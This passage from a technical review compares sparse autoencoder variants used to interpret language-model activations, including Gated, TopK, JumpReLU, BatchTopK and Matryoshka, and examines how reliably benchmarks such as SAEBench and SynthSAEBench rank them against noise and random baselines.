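Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can be inactive on any one input. *L0* is the average number of active latents per input. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, $x$ has 2,304 entries and $z$ might have 65,536.

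The original design minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the *L1 penalty*, adds up the latents' activations and pushes them toward zero. Training cannot minimize L0 in the same way, because the number of active latents changes in jumps and gives no gradient. Researchers also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, without using fewer latents.

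The L1 penalty makes activations too small, a side effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose a single latent would reconstruct $x$ perfectly with an activation of $z = 1$. The SAE minimizes $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation is half what it should be.

### What the variants change

*Gated* SAEs reduce shrinkage by separating two decisions: whether a latent is active, and how strongly. The encoder becomes

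$$z = \mathbb{1}\left[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\right] \odot \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b) + b_{\text{mag}}\right),$$

where the first factor is 1 for active latents and 0 for the rest. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls down the activations of the latents that pass. At many places in the models they tested, Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed only half the L0 for equally good reconstruction. They also took a finished ReLU SAE and corrected only the strengths of its activations. This recovered a small part of the improvement, so most of it came from learning better directions.

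*TopK* SAEs drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and set the others to zero, so users can choose L0 exactly. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. But every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is.

*JumpReLU* SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold $\tau_i$. If $a_i$ is the encoder's raw output for the latent, its activation is

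$$z_i = a_i \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[a_i > \tau_i\right],$$

so a latent stays inactive unless its raw output exceeds its threshold.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train JumpReLU SAEs to reduce L0, the number of active features, directly. L0 has no useful gradient, so they use an approximate one. They report that these SAEs reconstruct Gemma 2 9B activations better than Gated and TopK SAEs at the same L0.

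BatchTopK SAEs relax TopK's fixed limit of $k$ active latents per input. They keep the $Bk$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that BatchTopK always reconstructed activations better than TopK on two language models and about as well as JumpReLU.

*Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that part of the dictionary must work without the rest:

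$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, where $m$ takes values such as 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096. The loss trains the first 128 latents to reconstruct every activation as well as possible without the others, so they tend to learn common, general concepts. Researchers usually combine this loss with BatchTopK.

The variants also differ in how much tuning they need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that users of TopK and BatchTopK only have to choose $k$. JumpReLU has three settings: the strength of the penalty, the initial thresholds and the width of the region in which the approximate gradient applies. As with optimizers, the same number of trials would cover TopK's settings much better than JumpReLU's.

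### Reconstruction against L0

Researchers usually support a new variant by training SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plotting reconstruction error against L0. If the new curve lies below the old one, the new variant reconstructs activations more accurately at every L0.

Many researchers measure the effect on the language model instead of the squared error. They replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and record its average prediction loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$. The *loss recovered* is

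$$1 - \frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_{\text{original}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}},$$

where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when all the activations at that point are zero. This score tends to be flattering, because setting the activations to zero does enormous damage. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Yet with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

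A better curve also does not necessarily mean better concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1, but its latents would be no easier to understand than the activations.

*Feature absorption* is a more realistic problem. Suppose a language model represents a dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. An SAE with a latent for each direction must activate both to represent a dog. It could instead learn one latent for the sum of the two directions and leave the "animal" latent inactive on dogs. The reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so the curve improves. But anyone who uses the "animal" latent to find texts about animals will miss those about dogs.

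For Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction came with more interpretable latents. Twelve raters scored 342 latents as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The study was too small to establish whether Gated latents are more interpretable, but halving L0 clearly did not make them much more so.

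Gao and colleagues found more of a benefit for TopK. Individual TopK latents generally matched known concepts, such as sentiment, better than ReLU latents did. The team also described latents by simple word patterns, which predicted over 1.5 times as many of the activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly more false positives.

### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven types: the original ReLU design, the five newer variants and P-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the target L0 ranged from 20 to 640. Each SAE reconstructed activations from a middle layer of one of two language models, Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning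 rate and batch size.

The team then scored the SAEs with eight metrics:

| Metric | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activations with reconstructions and measure the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts, for example by sentiment, using only one or a few latents |
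| Absorption | Check how often the latents for a first letter miss words that begin with it |
| RAVEL | Change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language |
| Spurious correlation removal | Switch off latents to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switch off the latents for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work |
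| Unlearning | Suppress knowledge of dangerous biology while keeping other knowledge |

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. The rankings differed on the other metrics. Matryoshka was the best on five of the eight metrics in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, and it led by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. P-annealing consistently beat Gated on absorption, despite its worse reconstruction.

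Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. This fits comparisons among the newer variants, but ReLU had the worst reconstruction and also did worse than every other variant on absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. A large improvement in reconstruction may therefore indicate better performance on practical tasks, even if a small improvement does not.

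The Matryoshka result is easier to interpret than most because that version used BatchTopK's activation rule, so the two differ mainly in the nested loss. The nested loss also explains why absorption should decrease. When the first few hundred latents have to reconstruct the activations for a dog on their own, there is no specialized "dog" latent among them, so the "animal" latent has to be active. The effect of dictionary size fits this explanation. Larger dictionaries have more room for specialized latents, and absorption got worse with size for every variant, but only slightly for Matryoshka.

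Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other variants, and a large ReLU SAE did best at classifying texts from a single latent. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model does not represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work. Some of the metrics are also too noisy to separate variants with similar scores.

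### SynthSAEBench

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so SAEBench can check only a small sample of them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from a known dictionary. The dictionary has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some are active much more often than others, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only when its parent, "animal", is active.

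The comparison covered five variants, each trained with 4,096 latents: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each level. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a program adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target, so that the variants could be compared at equal sparsity.

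Because the true features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could measure directly how well each SAE had found them. They paired latents with true features and calculated how closely their directions matched. They also treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculated the $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall.

Matryoshka had the best scores on both measures despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as in SAEBench. Its $F_1$ score peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost identically. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but was poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its features got worse. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the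 activations. Because the true features are known here, this is the clearest evidence that the usual curve can favor a method that is worse at finding them.

The support for Matryoshka is weaker than it looks, because the artificial data contain the kind of hierarchy that suits its nested loss, and because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave it a new extra loss that revives unused latents in each part of the dictionary. The extra loss improved its results, especially at low L0. Matryoshka still led when the depth of the family trees and how strongly features occur together were changed. But when the strength of each feature's activation varied a lot, the old L1 design matched the true directions best. The ranking depends partly on properties of the data, and researchers do not know which values of those properties would be realistic.

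Researchers have started to test new methods on both benchmarks. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, introduced BeFOND, which has no encoder. It finds the active latents in repeated small steps, during which latents with overlapping directions suppress each other. On Gemma-2-2B with 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL and BatchTopK scored 0.748. When classifying texts with one latent, BeFOND was right 78.9% of the time and Matryoshka 77.4%. The standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.2 points for both, with three seeds for BeFOND and five for Matryoshka.

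This is much better evidence than a reconstruction curve, but it still comes from the method's inventors, one of whom also built SynthSAEBench. The SAEs they trained for the comparison saw only 50 million tokens, a tenth of the amount in SAEBench, which may be too little for such large dictionaries. However, JumpReLU SAEs that Google had trained on 8 billion tokens also scored lower than BeFOND. The comparison counts tokens rather than computing time, and each token takes longer to process with BeFOND because of its repeated steps. The same question arose about Muon's advantage over AdamW.

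### How the comparisons measure up

In the best audits of other families, independent researchers tuned each method separately, retuned the old baseline, repeated runs with different seeds, and reported results on data they had not used to choose settings. The table applies these standards to the two benchmarks and to the original tests of Gated and TopK SAEs. The inventors of these two SAEs treated their baselines quite differently from each other.

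| Comparison | Independent authors | Separate tuning | Seeds | Retuned baseline | Separate data for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated against ReLU | No | Partly | No repeats by design | Partly | No |
| TopK against older variants | No | Yes | No repeats reported | Yes | Not described |
| SAEBench | Partly | Sparsity only | About one run per setting | No | Little selection to separate |
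| SynthSAEBench | Yes | Partly | Five | Sparsity only | Not described |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues were fairly generous to the ReLU baseline when they compared it with Gated SAEs. They searched for the baseline's best learning rate on one small model, then used that rate for all their Gated SAEs. On the two larger models, they rescaled the baseline's loss and used higher learning rates for it, without a full new search. They also gave the baseline 50% more latents to make up for the extra computation that Gated SAEs need in training.

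They measured reconstruction on more than a million tokens held out from training. But their curves for Gemma-7B show only the runs that scored best on those same measurements, which is a mild form of test-set feedback. Their results also hint at how much runs vary. Two ReLU runs with the same listed settings ended with an L0 of 68 and 76 and recovered 84.2% and 85.6% of the loss, so a single run of each variant could not reliably show a difference of one percentage point.

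Gao and colleagues did the most thorough tuning. They tried five penalty strengths for both ReLU and Gated, with four learning rates for ReLU and three for Gated. They also tuned ProLU, an early relative of JumpReLU. TopK clearly beat ReLU, but with 32,768 latents its reconstruction error was comparable to Gated's. With 131,072 latents, TopK preserved the language model's predictions better than all the others did.

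The inventors of JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs also tested their own methods. SAEBench is more neutral but not fully independent, because its authors include inventors of five of the seven types, all except ReLU and TopK. Neel Nanda helped develop Gated, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Since team members helped invent several competing types, the team has no obvious reason to favor Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso invented none of the five variants they compared, although they modified one.

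SAEBench's main weakness is its shared learning rate of 0.0003. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same rate for Gated SAEs, but Gao and colleagues tried nothing above 0.0001 for them, even with much larger batches. The best rate may also depend on the size of the dictionary. For TopK, Gao and colleagues found that the highest rate at which training converged was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so it would fall by a factor of four between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. SAEBench used one rate for all sizes, so some of the apparent harm from larger dictionaries could come from the learning rate.

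Unequal tuning might also explain a disagreement about JumpReLU. Its inventors found that it reconstructed activations better than TopK, while Karvonen and colleagues found the opposite at low L0 in SAEBench. JumpReLU has more settings than TopK, but SAEBench varied only the one that controls sparsity. Like SAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same learning rate for every variant, but they adjusted JumpReLU's thresholds and gradient settings to suit their data, and it did about as well as BatchTopK. This is consistent with JumpReLU being under-tuned in SAEBench, but the studies also used different models and amounts of training data.

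The other gap is the lack of repeated training runs with different seeds. Seven types, three dictionary sizes, six levels of L0 and two language models make 252 combinations, so a collection of just over 200 SAEs has practically no room for repeats. Barez and colleagues note that SAEs trained with different seeds can learn substantially different latents, and that few comparisons properly account for this. They add that new variants appear faster than researchers can study and replicate the existing ones.

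None of these studies tuned every major SAE variant as thoroughly as the GAN and optimizer audits tuned their methods. The inventors of one variant did the most careful tuning. Only one comparison of several established variants was run by outside researchers with multiple random seeds, and it used artificial data.

Tuning the other variants' learning rates would probably not remove Matryoshka's advantage on absorption, because that advantage is large, has a plausible cause and fits the results on artificial data. The order of TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated is much less certain, because the differences between them are small and the studies disagree about it.

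A proper audit would be feasible. Testing seven variants at six levels of L0, on one language model and with one dictionary size, would take 1,050 training runs if each combination of variant and level got 20 settings and five further seeds. That is about five times as many runs as in SAEBench, but a third of the number in the GAN audit's wide search. On SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where an SAE trains in 15 to 20 minutes, the same number of runs would take about two weeks on a single graphics processor.

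## Can the benchmarks tell one sparse autoencoder from another?

An audit is no better than the score it relies on. In metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues could check whether the nearest image showed the right species of bird, because people had labeled the photos. No such labels exist for the concepts inside a language model, so researchers use *proxy metrics*, scores that stand in for a quality nobody can measure. A proxy that is too noisy cannot distinguish two SAEs. If it tracks the wrong thing, extra tuning and more seeds make the ranking more precise but don't correct it.

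*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of the scores in SAEBench, the usual benchmark for SAEs. Two failed several checks, and most of the others separated similar SAEs poorly. Chanin co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, which supplied the artificial data for one of the tests, so this is an insider's audit. The paper omits the absorption score, which measures one particular fault, and the unlearning score.

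### What the scores measure

*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a concept. For the concept "this text is in French", the software finds the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, then trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version, *sae-probes*, uses 113 datasets and tunes each classifier by cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data).

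*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. It learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it partly learns gender. The software then switches off the $N$ latents most closely associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. If $A$ stands for accuracy,

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

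where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ belongs to a classifier trained on balanced data. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, the unbiased one 90%, and switching off the latents raises the first to 75%, the score is 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses one classifier per class, for example one for accountants and one for dentists. It switches off the $N$ latents that matter most to the accountant classifier. The score is the accuracy this classifier loses minus the average accuracy the other classifiers lose. A high score means different classes depend on different latents.

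For *automated interpretability*, a language model reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent, given four that do and ten chosen at random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. Even with a useless description, a model could score about 71% by always answering "no", which is only about 11 to 16 points below the 82% to 87% that four widely used SAEs scored in the audit.

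*RAVEL* tests whether editing a language model's latents can change one fact without changing others. It copies the values of some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the *cause* score) but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris (the *isolation* score). The *disentanglement* score is the average of the two.

### One SAE, scored five times

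Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, one with about 65,000 latents from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Only the test's random seed changed between runs, so any variation in the scores was noise from the test.

Suppose that a researcher scores two equally good SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly, and an estimate $s$ from five runs could easily be too low. Chanin therefore replaced the usual multiplier for a 95% test, 1.96, with the larger one for five runs, 2.776. The *minimum reliable difference* is

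$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For sparse probing with one latent, $s$ is 0.009, so the minimum is 0.035. An SAE that scores 75% is therefore not reliably better than one that scores 72%. For TPP with 50 latents, $s$ is 0.021 and the minimum is 0.083. The SAE's average score was only 0.094, so another SAE would have to score almost twice as high to be reliably better.

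| Score | Mean | Minimum reliable difference | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.6% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 11% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 18% |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | 25% |
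| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 88% |

By Chanin's formula, averaging several runs per SAE lowers the minimum to about 2.3$s$ with three runs and 1.5$s$ with five. The paper gives 1.6$s$ and 1.0$s$, which are too low and don't follow from the formula. The noise also depends on the SAE. For SCR with 500 latents, the standard deviation was 0.022 on the Gemma Scope SAE but 0.060 on one trained on GPT-2.

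These minimums account for noise in scoring but not for differences between training seeds, so a researcher comparing two designs also has to repeat the training with different seeds.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Scores on a good benchmark should generally rise as training continues. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved, but TPP and SCR got worse with 500 latents switched off. TPP fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens, depending on the SAE. It also fell on all four SAEs when 50 or 100 latents were switched off, but rose when 10 or fewer were.

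This test assumes that longer training makes an SAE better in every respect, which may be false. Feature absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents, so its reconstruction could improve while its concepts became less cleanly separated. This could explain why SCR scores with 10 latents fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka ones, whose design resists absorption. It is a less convincing explanation for the results with 500 latents, where scores fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too. Chanin did not measure absorption during training, so the explanation remains untested.

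The same training runs show how well each score separates four deliberately different SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical variation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes and 2.8 to 4.2 for standard sparse probing. It was only 1.8 for automated interpretability, even though that score hardly changes when the test is repeated. For RAVEL's cause and isolation scores it was 1.0 and 0.7, so picking the best SAE from one checkpoint would be little better than chance.

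### Checking against known features

A score could pass both of these tests and still measure something irrelevant, so the third test used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, its artificial activations are built as sums of feature directions, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success there is much weaker evidence of how an SAE will perform on a real model.

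Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of L0, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The test could not include automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. A value of 1 means the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation.

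| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1, 4, 16) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best but could not separate the better SAEs on single features. With 16 latents, nearly all of them scored above 99%, even though their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

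TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to quality. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so they could not represent most of the rarer features. Yet TPP tracked quality better on groups of features the SAEs did not cover (0.42) than on groups they did cover.

SCR with 10 latents has a serious flaw, despite its respectable result in the table. Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in one latent, so switching off ten also removes nine others that the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents loses fewer of those others. This could also explain the negative correlation with 500 latents. The artificial test probably exaggerates the problem, because 500 is 12% of all latents in these small dictionaries but less than 1% in a dictionary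 of 65,000.

Chanin adds that the correlation for SCR with 10 latents falls from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data change. This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, too few for even a correlation of 0.90 to be statistically significant.

### Four versions of one design

Researchers more often compare small changes than completely different designs. Chanin imitated this with four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, which differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step uses (one to four). Each version was trained with three seeds, and nine checkpoints per run went into the analysis. The variation in every score then has three sources: the version, the training seed and the checkpoint. The share due to the version is

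$$\frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four measure reconstruction and basic properties of the SAE, and the other three are sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five (0.25) and RAVEL's disentanglement score (0.25). For standard sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

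On nine of the 34 scores, a different version came first with each of the three seeds. This sounds damning, but if four versions were equally good, it would happen by chance with probability

$$\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = \frac{3}{8},$$

or on about 13 of 34 scores. Chanin accordingly treats the count as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

The bigger difficulty is that the four versions may be almost equally good at finding concepts. If so, a reliable score should fail to separate them. The version with one nested size had the best reconstruction with every seed, but sae-probes with five latents scored the version with two highest, also with every seed. The experiment shows that most of these scores cannot guide a choice between such versions after three runs of each, but it cannot show how large a difference they missed.

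The scores also agreed less on the four Matryoshka versions than on the four very different SAEs. The average rank correlation between two scores was 0.44 for the very different SAEs but 0.08 for the Matryoshka versions, so the order on one score was almost useless for predicting the order on another. The correlation between sparse probing with one latent and with ten was even negative, at −0.4, though four SAEs are too few for any single correlation to mean much.

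### Which scores held up?

Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable score and advises against SCR and TPP. Its scores are stable partly because it averages over more datasets, which cancels some of the random error. But if the errors were independent, going from 35 tasks to 113 datasets would reduce the noise by a factor of only 1.8. With one latent, the noise fell by a factor of about nine, so the more careful tuning of the classifiers probably helped too.

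Sparse probing, however, uses only the latents' activations and ignores their directions. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its directions so that every latent had the wrong one. The SAE's scores on both kinds of sparse probing and on automated interpretability barely changed. Its SCR score fell from 0.21 to zero, its TPP score from 0.05 to almost zero, and its RAVEL disentanglement score from 0.70 to 0.29. A researcher who dropped SCR and TPP and kept only sae-probes could therefore not tell whether an SAE's directions are useful for changing a model's behavior. RAVEL can test this, but SAEBench supports it only for Gemma-2-2B.

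The case against TPP is stronger than the case against SCR, at least with small numbers of latents. Karvonen and colleagues had also advised against using 500 latents, where some of the failures occurred. They reported their main results with 20, found similar patterns from 5 to 50, and warned that these patterns break down at 500. They also acknowledged that some scores were noisy. But the audit's results contradict theirs at 50 latents, where SCR already had a negative correlation with true quality (−0.31).

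SAEBench's other authors do not appear to have replied publicly. In early May 2026, shortly before the audit, the documentation for the benchmark's software package, *SAE Bench*, listed sae-probes alongside SCR and TPP. It also included advice to compare SAEs at several levels of L0, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.

### The trouble with automated descriptions

Automated interpretability did fairly well when Chanin repeated it, changing only the seed. But different papers use different texts, language models and prompts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied these choices for SAEs trained on two language models and scored about 250 latents per experiment in four ways.

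In every case, the choices together explained more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten highest-scoring latents from one draw often overlapped with the ten from another draw no more than expected by chance. Anyone who picks latents by their score, for example to steer a model, may therefore be picking them almost at random.

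This is compatible with Chanin's result, because errors in individual latents mostly cancel in an average over 1,000. The type of SAE still has an effect. With all other choices fixed, Matryoshka and the original ReLU design differed by 0.44 standard deviations on one score, a clear difference with 250 latents each. But that score's average ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts, so copying a rival's interpretability score from another paper is as risky as copying a baseline's accuracy. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with new draws and reporting how well the results agree.

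### Proposed replacements

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs without a language-model judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of short stories on 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. In one pair, for example, one story describes an immensely powerful computer and the other describes a useless device. The software averages each latent's activation over each story and takes the largest difference between the two averages for any latent. It then adds a number for how far the most unusual latent departs from its average over all the stories, and subtracts a penalty for a high L0. The same SAE always gets the same score.

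On 48 SAEs, CE-Bench's score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's automated interpretability score, and the two agreed on 77% of pairs. The correlation is somewhat inflated because Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of the L0 penalty by its agreement on the same 48 SAEs, which is a form of test-set feedback. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55. The SAEs also varied widely in L0, so some of the agreement may arise only because both scores prefer sparser SAEs. The study does not report whether CE-Bench can separate two designs at the same L0, which is what researchers need to know. At best, CE-Bench reproduces the automated interpretability score, which is itself a proxy with no confirmed link to real concepts.

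Other proposals measure different properties. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, score how coherent the inputs that activate a latent are, without labels or an outside model. They tested this on image models and image-text models. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* checks whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same directions, using random dictionaries for comparison. With little training, reconstruction can seem to have settled while the similarity between seeds is within 1.5% of the random level. This check would expose an SAE whose latents depend on the seed, but it would miss a mistake, such as absorption, that an SAE could make with every seed.

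### Applying the thresholds to published gains

Matryoshka led on SCR in SAEBench by 30% to 40%. For SCR with 20 latents, the Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.008, which gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.03, or 12%. Matryoshka's lead is much too large to be scoring noise. It is now doubtful that a higher SCR score means a better SAE, so the similar lead on absorption, which the audit did not examine, is the better argument for Matryoshka.

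BeFOND, the SAE without an encoder, led BatchTopK by 0.079 on RAVEL. That is about 20 times the minimum for the disentanglement score and slightly above the 0.075 minimum for the much noisier cause score. Its lead over Matryoshka in classifying texts with one latent was only 1.5 percentage points. A single run of standard sparse probing would not have been enough to tell this lead from noise, because the minimum there is 3.5 points. With sae-probes, one run of each SAE would have been enough to rule out scoring noise, because the minimum is 0.4 points. The lead is also well outside the variation between seeds that BeFOND's inventors measured.

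## Do sparse autoencoders beat random and simple baselines?

Even if researchers agreed on the best SAE variant, it might still be worse than a much simpler method. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-ran neural recommenders, some did better than others, but only one clearly beat the simple methods. Matryoshka could likewise be the best SAE at separating concepts and still be a worse tool than a linear classifier. To test whether SAEs are worth using, researchers have compared them with partly random SAEs and with methods that need no SAE.

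### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

If a score shows that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts, an SAE that was prevented from learning them should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three restricted designs. The *frozen decoder* keeps each latent's random initial direction fixed during training, while the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, learns as usual. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above (identical directions have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0). The *frozen encoder* keeps its random weights and trains only its thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent.

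The team trained these designs and ordinary SAEs, all with 73,728 latents, on 500 million tokens of activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's disentanglement score).

These figures come from different baselines, and none of the three did well on everything. For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

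| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing result in the abstract comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at causal editing, while the editing result comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was 13 points behind the trained SAE in probing with five latents.

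Tests also differ in which part of the SAE they use. Sparse probing and automated interpretability don't use the latents' directions, as Chanin's shuffling test showed, so it isn't surprising that an SAE with random directions and a trained encoder does well on them. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two tests, and it did clearly worse. Its probing score was 8 points lower than the trained SAE's, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

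Still, 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a concept by chance. This makes a probing score of 0.72 less impressive than it looks.

Causal editing also has a high floor, because an edit that changes nothing averages 0.5: it scores 0 for changing the chosen fact and 1 for preserving the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527. Such close scores mainly show that the test hardly works at that layer.

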